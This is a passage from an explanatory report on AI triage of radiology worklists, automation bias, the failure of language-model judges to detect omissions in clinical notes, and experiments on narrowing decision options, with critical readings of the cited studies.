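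The software more than halved the average wait for a pneumothorax. But it also raised the longest wait from about 15 hours to almost 20, because a pneumothorax it missed could go to the end of the list. With a perfect classifier the longest wait was just over five hours, so most of the long waits came from the software's mistakes.

Reducing the misses from 18% to 5% did not shorten the longest wait. A probable reason is that, as in the worked queue, fewer patients were missed but more X-rays overtook each of them. The maximum is a weak measure, though, because it depends on a single case among roughly 38,000 simulated pneumothoraces, so part of the gap between 1,178 and 1,293 minutes may be chance. An average for the missed patients alone would have been more informative, but Baltruschat and his co-authors give only the average for all patients with the condition.

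Normal X-rays waited 34 minutes longer on average. This delay is an accepted part of the design, and for a patient with nothing wrong it mostly means a longer time worrying. Delay matters more when a finding is serious but ranked low. The radiologists ranked a mass, which can be a tumour, seventh out of eight, and the software missed about half of the masses. The average time for a mass still fell from 81 minutes to 64, but the longest rose from 902 minutes to 1,556.

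The order of the list was a coarse judgement, because the software recorded only whether a finding was present. It therefore put a slight pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) ahead of a severe atelectasis (a part of the lung without air), though Baltruschat and colleagues acknowledge that the atelectasis could be more dangerous.

### Maximum waits

A limit on how long any scan can wait can protect patients whose findings the software misses. In the Hamburg simulation, an X-ray that reached the limit moved to the front of the queue. This cut the longest time for a pneumothorax from 1,178 minutes to 979 and for a pleural effusion from 2,144 to 1,357. Average times rose by only about three minutes for the two most urgent findings. They fell slightly for the other six because the rule moved up some of the cases that the software had missed.

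With a maximum wait, the longest wait for a pneumothorax patient was still 979 minutes, compared with 890 when radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a maximum wait solves the problem of missed cases. A shorter limit would not necessarily help either because, as they point out, if the limit is too short, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority and the list is back in order of arrival.

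A department can let a scan's priority rise as it waits, instead of setting a fixed limit. An earlier simulation, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays*, ordered 15,887 X-rays by both predicted urgency and waiting time. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) analyses how such a rule performs when a service is close to full. In this model, each class of patient gains priority at its own rate, and the service always takes the patient with the highest priority next.

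Suppose that in the one-radiologist department flagged scans gain priority five times as fast as unflagged ones. At 80% load, the formula that Oz and colleagues use gives average waits of about 50 minutes for flagged scans and 138 for unflagged ones, compared with 29 and 143 when flagged scans always go first. Missed patients therefore wait about five minutes less. At 95% load, the rule lengthens the average wait for flagged scans by about two hours, from 35 minutes to 161, and shortens it for unflagged ones by about half an hour, from 704 minutes to 672.

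Oz and colleagues proved that when priority builds up gradually, waits grow without limit for every class, including the most urgent, as the load approaches 100%. With fixed priority, this happens only to the lowest class. They therefore suggest a mixture for busy periods, in which the lowest class always goes last and priority builds up only among the others. This is sensible if patients are classified correctly. But in a department that relies on software to assign the classes, the lowest class also contains the urgent patients the software missed, and the mixture would give them no protection when the queue is longest.

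When scans arrive faster than the radiologist can read them, some are left unread instead of just being read late. Suppose the load rises to 110% of the radiologist's capacity, with a fifth of scans flagged as before. Flagged scans take up 22% of the radiologist's time and wait only about 38 minutes. The unflagged scans need 88% but get the remaining 78%, so the backlog grows by about eight scans for every 40 hours of reading until demand falls or the hospital finds more staff. A manager who checked only the waiting times of flagged scans would see a rise from 29 minutes to 38 and might conclude that the department was coping. The office with 10,000 reports is a more extreme case, because its staff can investigate only one report in 20. Promising to get to the low-ranked reports later would be much the same as closing them.

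Reordering the queue doesn't give the radiologist more time, but faster reading does. If the radiologist needed 24 minutes a scan instead of 30, the load would fall from 80% to 64%, and unflagged scans would wait about 49 minutes, compared with the 120 that everyone waited before. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and later read the same X-rays from a reordered list, with software also drafting the reports. Their median time per report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The average time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays, and from 826 to 88 for normal ones.

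Those figures overstate what patients would notice, because timing started at the reading session, not at the X-ray. The radiologists had also seen every image at least four weeks earlier. But reordering would have pushed normal X-rays back, so it doesn't easily explain their result. The gain must have come largely from faster reporting.

### Urgent conditions that no tool looks for

A tool for a rare condition delays other patients very little. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at the University of Chicago that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 after the hospital introduced the tool. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could be due to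 chance. The researchers' queue model had estimated savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, so it predicted the difference between busy and quiet hours well.

The Chicago researchers reported times only for patients who had a clot, but their other figures suggest that everyone else waited little longer. The same radiologists read many kinds of scan, and the tool would have flagged only about one in 200 of the exams in their queue. Saving 20 or 30 minutes on that one exam would delay each of the other 199 by well under a minute on average. A patient whose clot the tool missed was probably hardly worse off than before.

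The delays add up when a hospital installs several tools. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA modelled a radiologist reading brain scans from patients with one of three conditions: a blocked large artery in the brain, subdural haemorrhage (bleeding under the brain's tough outer lining) or subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding in the space closer to the brain's surface). In the model, the hospital has a tool for blocked arteries and one for subdural haemorrhage, but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage. For the example, the researchers ranked subarachnoid haemorrhage as more urgent than subdural.

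Patients with the two targeted conditions got their results sooner, but patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited significantly longer than with no tools. Under the FDA team's assumptions about disease rates and accuracy, the formulas for the one-radiologist queue give an average wait of 120 minutes without the tools, at 80% load and 30 minutes a scan. With both tools, the wait falls to about 38 minutes for a blocked artery and 37 for a subdural haemorrhage, but rises to about 140 for a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Neither tool has made a mistake about most of these delayed patients. The subdural tool correctly reports that they have no subdural haemorrhage, so the radiologist sees them later.

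The researchers also tried ranking the flagged scans among themselves, so that suspected blocked arteries went ahead of suspected subdural haemorrhages. This made almost no difference to patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which no tool was looking for, because they came last either way. Letting the subdural tool raise more false alarms did help them, because it also examined their scans and moved more of them to the front by accident. With enough false alarms, their average delay became a time saving, while patients with a subdural haemorrhage lost part of their advantage.

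A hospital could also buy a tool for subarachnoid haemorrhage. In a simpler version of the model, adding a tool for subdural bleeding turned the delay for patients with that condition into a time saving, and patients with blocked arteries waited only slightly longer. But each new tool flags more scans, so patients with urgent conditions that still have no tool wait longer.

Mastrianni and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "no prior work exists to quantify the possible delay in care" for patients whom such tools move back. But five years earlier, the Hamburg simulation had reported longer times for normal X-rays and longer maximum times for missed findings. The FDA team added the calculation for patients with an urgent condition that none of the tools is designed to find. A test that covers only the condition a tool is designed to find, as in Chicago, cannot detect the delay for these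 patients. Nobody has yet checked the multi-tool model against a real hospital, partly because the researchers would need to know every patient's condition as well as when each scan arrived and each report was finished.

### The LungIMPACT trial

Evidence from hospitals on whether reordering saves time is mixed. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut reporting times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent notifications. The paper lists the handling of urgent cases that the software moves down as an open question. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), a Yale team reported at an April 2026 conference that a triage tool for pulmonary embolism had shortened neither reporting times nor hospital stays.

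Most such studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a tool, when staffing and procedures may have changed too. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial, LungIMPACT. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested from five hospital trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each working day at each site to have alerts or no alerts. On alert days, the software flagged in the radiology worklist any X-rays it judged abnormal, so that staff could report on them immediately. Staff could see the software's markings on the images in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of prioritisation rather than of AI help with reading X-rays.

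| Outcome (median) | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| X-ray to start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly between the groups. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, so the median time to a scan was longer than the time to a diagnosis. When the researchers counted only CT scans within 14 days, the median was eight days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

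The trial is good evidence that reordering alone did not greatly speed up lung cancer diagnosis in these hospitals, but it can't rule out a modest effect. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the results are compatible with prioritisation making diagnosis anywhere from 17% faster to 16% slower. In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it. Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals in this setting leave prioritisation out when they install such software.

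If getting a report 13 hours sooner made no detectable difference to when doctors diagnosed a cancer, getting it a few hours later probably made little difference to the patients whom the software moved back. This would not hold for a stroke or a collapsed lung, where treatment can begin within minutes of the report.

The published reporting times combine flagged and unflagged X-rays, so it is unknown how long the unflagged patients waited. On days without prioritisation, a quarter of reports were ready within 15.8 hours and another quarter took more than 99 hours. With prioritisation, those figures were 6.6 and 93.1 hours. The fastest reports became much faster, and there is no sign of a general slowdown among the rest. But an X-ray at the back of the queue, possibly one with a missed cancer, could have taken 150 hours instead of 110 without changing any of these figures.

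It is also unclear where the time came from. In the one-radiologist queue, flagged scans gain exactly as much time as the others lose. Staff in the trial may have taken time from scans outside it, such as those of hospital inpatients, from the comparison group, or both. Reports took a day or two, so X-rays from different days must often have waited in the same queue. An alert on Tuesday could have put a patient ahead of someone who had come on Monday, a day without prioritisation. The comparison group would then have waited longer than usual, and part of the 13-hour gain would reflect that delay rather than faster reporting.

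The software labelled the X-rays of 55 of the 558 cancer patients as normal. Radiologists or reporting radiographers noted an abnormality in 22 of these, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days for the 450 patients whose X-rays were marked as abnormal by both the software and the staff. The difference could be due to chance. Staff also reported the other 33 as normal, and the median for those patients was 177 days. Queue position contributed little to that delay, because the staff's report gave no reason to act. Some patients whose X-rays the software marked as abnormal also waited months. Staff reported 53 of these X-rays as normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 106 days.

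These figures combine days with and without prioritisation, so they do not show whether moving an X-ray back delayed anyone's diagnosis. Among the 55 patients the software missed, the researchers could compare time to diagnosis for those X-rayed on days with prioritisation and those X-rayed on days without it. With fewer than 30 patients in each group, only a very large delay would stand out. Reporting times would be a more sensitive measure because the trial has tens of thousands of them, but this comparison would work only if the hospitals recorded which X-rays the software had flagged.

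## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

In the LungIMPACT trial, staff reported cancer patients' X-rays as normal 60% of the time when the software had labelled them normal, but only 11% of the time when it had marked them as abnormal. Staff could see the software's markings, so a "normal" label may have reassured them. But some cancers barely show on an X-ray, so the software and staff would both tend to miss them. We would need an experiment in which people review comparable cases with and without the software to separate the two explanations.

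### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. It causes two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert. In an *omission error*, the user overlooks a problem because no alert appeared. (The omissions described earlier were the system's, not the user's.) *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) gives the example of an inexperienced nurse who delays reporting a patient's slight decline because "the system did not flag anything".

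The absence of an alert can be evidence that a patient is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on the system's recall. In the Michigan test of Epic's original sepsis model, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospital stays and in 5.4% of those the model did not flag, so the lack of a flag should have given a doctor almost no reassurance. If the model had caught 90% of sepsis cases with the same number of false alarms, fewer than 1% of unflagged stays would have involved sepsis, and some reassurance would have been reasonable. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for being reassured by the lack of a flag regardless of how many cases the system misses. It predicts that this habit will become more dangerous as clinicians trust AI more, but does not test this experimentally.

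### The prescribing experiment

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a medicine could harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the warnings are wrong. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients each. For each patient, the students got a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was too dangerous for that patient to take at all.

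Each student worked through three scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. In the incorrect condition, no alert appeared for the dangerous medicine, and a false alert appeared for a safe one. Students could open a drug reference at any time, and the experimenters had told them to check the alerts against it because alerts were occasionally wrong.

| Alerts | Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
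|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% of scenarios | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and his co-authors describe the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% as 28.7% more missed errors, but 28.7 is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, students missed the error about 58% more often than they did with no alerts.

A heavy workload does not explain the result. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed the error in 79% of scenarios with three medicines and 75% of scenarios with eight. Interrupting students partway through made no significant difference either.

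The experiment is limited as evidence about missing alerts because whenever the alert for the dangerous medicine failed to appear, a false alert appeared in the same scenario. Students may have stopped looking because they assumed the software had found the problem, so the 28.7 points combine the effects of a missing alert and a distracting one. The participants were also students in a simulation, and every scenario contained an error, which is far from true on a ward.

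Alerts can still do more good than harm. If doctors behaved like these students, alerts would reduce the number of missed errors as long as they caught more than about 41% of all errors. With alerts that caught 80%, doctors would miss 22% of errors instead of 49%. But no alert would have appeared for about seven in ten of the errors they still missed, and those patients would have been safer if the hospital had never introduced alerts.

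### Recent experiments mostly test wrong advice

Evidence that people overlook unflagged problems comes largely from studies of older technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in aviation and monitoring, where users of automated systems without AI overlooked problems the systems had failed to flag. Lyell and colleagues cite two studies that found the same with early software for detecting cancer in mammograms.

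Most recent experiments with AI instead show people something false and count how many accept it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues gave nine radiologists brain scans on which the software had marked aneurysms that were not there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its design could not measure failures to act when no prompt appears.

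The closest recent test of missing prompts, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, reports cancers that pathologists missed under the influence of AI assistance and identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. A cleaner experiment would compare readings of the same abnormal images without AI and with AI that leaves the abnormality unmarked and adds no false marks elsewhere.

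Laboratory studies may also overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no automation bias in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks that resembled their real work.

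People can even be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied screening in which a second reader checks the first reading of each mammogram. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if AI had made that reading as if a human had. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI was worse at recognising healthy patients.

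The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. This suggests that omissions may be especially likely to go uncorrected, because a person can reject a wrong suggestion by examining it but may have to search the whole case to find a missing one.

One remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. A radiologist could do this with a single scan, but the office with 10,000 reports could not, because it bought the model to avoid reading them all. The paper applies the idea to language models that check software for security flaws, and examines whether they rely too much on another program's assurances.

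### Language models and missing text

If staff do not notice what is missing, an organisation could ask a language model to look for it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on an easy version of this task. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. An ordinary program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

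The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100 with a measure that combines precision and recall. The best model averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the software documents. Models did far better with additions. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5, compared with 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 when lines were deleted.

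Fu and his co-authors suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the relevance of each earlier piece of text when it writes the next word. Attention can give weight to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because a deleted line leaves no text to weigh. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

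The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker at every gap would help any reader. Even with the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on the software documents, so gaps in the text cannot be the only difficulty. All 14 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle omissions in general, because a real reviewer rarely has a complete copy to compare against and may need to spot a missing argument rather than a missing line.

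### A benchmark of clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often check the notes with an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these judges can detect omissions. The study comes from Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and one of the judges tested was its own.

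The researchers needed notes that they knew lacked a specific fact. They could not assume that clinicians' existing notes were complete, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in important ways. They had a language model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and had other models audit the list. They then repaired each note to match its list and removed one fact from the note.

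Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a clinical note. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact. It rejected the rest mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally, and the team discarded them. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 intact notes. Of the 293 notes with a fact removed, 150 had lost every trace of it, 86 kept a fragment, and 57 restated it elsewhere.

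Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score out of 10
- whether to ask the model once or eight times.

They first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The eight judges' rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered content, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with omissions.

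A hospital has no intact version to compare with a note, so the more practical test is whether a judge flags a flawed note when it sees only that note. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact ones.

### Five remedies that failed

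Three choices defined the eight judges and were also the first three remedies: asking about missing information, using scores, and asking eight times. Each slightly improved the comparison between paired notes, but none made a judge useful on single notes.

The fourth remedy was to reword the judge's instructions. Composo's own judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. With that instruction deleted, the judge flagged 13.1% of omissions, down from 16.4%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. All three versions also flagged 12.1% of intact notes, which the researchers considered too many for practical use.

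The fifth remedy was a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the versions that scored best, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

These failures are partly due to the setup, which made the judges answer briefly and without reasoning first. In a smaller test on 131 notes with omissions, letting a plain judge reason at length raised its paired score from 0.57 to 0.67. The choice of model also matters. With a Google Gemini model, the gap between added content and omissions remained, but one simple judge flagged 20% of notes with an omission and only 2% of intact ones. The Gemini model did some reasoning before it answered, which may have helped.

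### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a list of facts to check. In their main method, one step extracts the important facts from the transcript without access to the note, another audits the facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The method flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent, and names that fact.

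The second method came from the program that rewrote prompts. One of its winning prompts was an instruction to list the facts and then check them, but the judge had no room to do so. Fox and colleagues ran the same prompt again with room to reason. Of the methods they tried with the same judge model, it caught the most omissions among those that flagged no more than 10% of intact notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
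|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps: list facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it returns only a score, so a doctor has to reread the note to find what is missing. The separate steps give the doctor a specific missing fact to look for, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

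Both methods still miss most omissions, and they miss almost all of them when the note mentions the fact elsewhere. For example, a note may leave a finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Some of these omissions matter less, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

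Checking a note against a list of facts can also make a reviewer worse at spotting invented statements. A score based on how many of the listed facts the note contains achieved only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented statement does not remove any fact from the note. An organisation that uses this method therefore needs a separate check for false statements.

The researchers then ran both methods on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. At the original settings, the separate steps flagged 52% of notes with a verified omission and 22% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. Real notes leave out more than one fact, so some of the flags in the second group were probably correct. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32% of the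 first group and 5% of the second. A hospital would have to make a similar adjustment for its own notes.

One objection is that the main method resembles the way the team built the benchmark, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder method with different prompts ranked paired notes about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the main method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the main method on all ten. But the physician was a co-author, and no outside clinician has labelled the omissions in the benchmark.

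### How physicians compare

Unlike the models, people may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a 2025 experiment that Fox's team cites, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each.

The comparison with the LLM judges is loose because the physicians reviewed short messages instead of clinical notes and had no source document. A reviewer with a transcript can check each statement against it, which should make false statements easier to catch. Without a transcript, people may do equally badly on both kinds of error for that reason alone. The lack of a source probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the best of the eight judges scored 0.83 on altered medical texts even without one.

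Other results for human reviewers vary widely. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians who had the source document caught 50.4% of omissions in one study, and that radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in another. Missing words are easier to spot because the sentence around them often stops making sense. Fox's team did not test people on its own notes. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to identify. These results do not support a firm claim that people find omissions as easily as other errors.

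### Giving the reviewer something to check

A reviewer asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to look up and must first think of what ought to be there. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They argue that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name.

A list of the usual options helps a reviewer notice what is missing, because the reviewer can ask about each option without having to think of it first. A caseworker who sees a recommendation to move an elderly man into a care home may not think of paid help at home. If the office keeps a list of the usual care arrangements, the caseworker can ask why the system left out each of the others. This approach would not work for the office's 9,500 unselected reports, which are already listed, because nobody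 has time to read the whole list. An auditor would have to check a sample.

Someone also has to judge which facts a doctor needs and put those on the list, since good notes leave out many true facts. When Fox and colleagues first asked two models to grade how important each fact was, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much better with written grading rules. Even then, the results depended heavily on how important a missing fact had to be for a note to be flagged. Flagging notes that lacked either a critical or a supporting fact, instead of only those that lacked a critical one, raised detection from 24.6% to 59.0%, but it also flagged more than a third of the intact notes.

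The list should come from the case, not the system's output, or it will have the same gaps. The main method therefore extracts the facts before any model sees the note. But this method can find only what the transcript contains, so a symptom the patient never mentioned will be missing from both the list and the output.

Having a list is also not enough. The students in the prescribing experiment sometimes had only three medicines to check, with a reference to look them up in, and when the alerts were incorrect they still missed the dangerous one about four times in five. Fox and colleagues found something similar with models. Giving an ordinary model judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired result from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact, using a similar list, raised it to 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from requiring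 the separate verdicts. Prescribing software could likewise ask doctors to confirm each medicine separately, though they might learn to click through the confirmations without checking.

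## When it is justified to narrow the options

Leaving options out can help the person who has to choose, provided the system leaves out the right ones. If an office has 10,000 reports and must pick 500 to investigate, showing its staff all 10,000 does not help them pick.

A second argument for narrowing the options is that users no longer have to decide how far to trust the system. It removes the weak options, and they choose among the rest. When users are instead free to reject a recommendation, the result depends on how well they can tell when the system is wrong, and they often cannot. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experiments typically fail to find *complementarity*, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

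### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle and tested on a game in which a fire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others to healthy tiles beside them. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

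An AI model trained on 150,000 simulated games scores each burning tile by how well the game should go if the player puts that tile out next. The system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then keeps the best tile and every tile whose score is within a set margin of the best. A margin of 1 lets the player choose any burning tile, while a margin of 0 usually leaves only the best one.

Suppose five tiles are burning, and the model predicts how many more tiles the player will lose after each choice. With a margin of 0.10, the system would treat them as follows:

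| Burning tile | Predicted further losses | Rescaled score | Gap to the best | Can the player choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | Always |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Always |
| C | 22.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | About 5% of the time |
| D | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Practically never |
| E | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | Practically never |

Tile C sometimes gets in because the system adds a small random bonus to every score except the best. The bonus is usually below 0.01, and tile C needs at least 0.02.

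The randomness helps the researchers find the best margin. Without it, raising the margin from 0.119 to 0.121 would suddenly make tile C available. With it, the chance of each shortlist changes gradually as the margin changes, and the researchers proved that players' average results do too. Their search algorithm can therefore test one margin in the middle of each interval, drop the intervals that do much worse than the best one, split the rest in half and repeat. If results could jump, the algorithm might drop an interval that contains an excellent margin because the one it tested there was poor.

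The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten games with various margins. The system faded the tiles that players could not choose but left them visible on the map. At the best margin, about 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who chose freely, and 2.31% higher than the model achieved alone. Each tile that catches fire reduces the reward by one point, so the players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people who chose freely.

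Most of that improvement came from the model. The two percentages imply that the model playing alone would have cut losses by about 28%, so the players' choices added less than two percentage points. That is still a gain over a model that plays far better than unaided people.

The game was also a favourable test because the model and the players had the same goal. The researchers trained the model to save as many tiles as possible and doubled the pay of the top-scoring players. In a real fire, a commander may care more about a school than a larger area of scrub, and a system that counts only area could remove the option of protecting the school. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a toy game, with the same margin on every turn, and that high-stakes uses would also have to account for safety and fairness.

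### The drone experiment

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how narrowing the options affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Near the end of each video, an alarm signalled a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, participants saw six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had up to seven seconds to choose one. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, the system greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one available.

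The researchers simulated the AI system and designed it to always be right. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and participants could always select it. The wrong actions left available were the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study, as Faas, Bergs and colleagues explain in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a fuller report on the same experiment. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

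Participants with a single action saved the drone more often than the other groups, which was almost inevitable because they only had to press one button in time. They also felt less responsible for the final crash. Although the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly overall in accuracy or felt responsibility, a more detailed analysis in the 2024 report suggests that narrowing the options helped beginners. Participants with six actions started about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two, but the gap had closed by the ninth video.

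Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. These findings concern perceived responsibility and do not settle who is actually responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without making users feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

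The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Participants rated their responsibility for a crash that no action could have prevented, so none of them had a meaningful choice in that video. Those with two or more buttons still felt more responsible, perhaps because some of the actions looked plausible. The ratings show that people feel responsible when they appear to have had a choice, whether or not the choice was real. They are also self-reports from a simulation, where nobody had to answer for a real crash. Because the unavailable actions stayed on the screen in grey, the results may not apply to a system that hides them.

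The two experiments suggest that narrowing is legitimate when the removed options are truly worse, a meaningful choice remains, and the user can see that options have been removed and can recover them.

### The removed options are truly worse

A shortlist can improve decisions on average and still make some worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) is about *counterfactual harm*, which occurs when a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the system. Suppose staff would get 760 of 1,000 decisions right unaided. A shortlist corrects 120 of their mistakes but removes the right answer in 10 cases that they would have got right. Accuracy rises from 76% to 87%, but the people affected by those 10 decisions are worse off.

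In two datasets of people identifying objects in distorted photographs, every degree of narrowing caused some of this harm, so a limit on the rate of harm is a more realistic standard than a promise that every removed option is worse. The settings with the highest accuracy harmed more than 1% of decisions. Designers therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up for less harm.

Before installing a system, an organisation can estimate how often its shortlist would prevent a correct decision. Staff decide past cases without help, and the organisation counts how often a correct decision is missing from the shortlist the system would have offered. The estimate assumes that people never do worse with a shorter list that still includes the right answer. Nobody can check this directly, because a person who has already decided a case cannot come to it fresh a second time.

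A system can also remove good options because of how it measures "worse". If the wildfire system rescales its scores each turn, as its description implies, small differences can look large. Three tiles with predicted losses of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 would score 1, 0.5 and 0, so a margin of 0.10 would usually remove two options that are practically as good as the first. A margin of one extra lost tile, for example, would keep all three.

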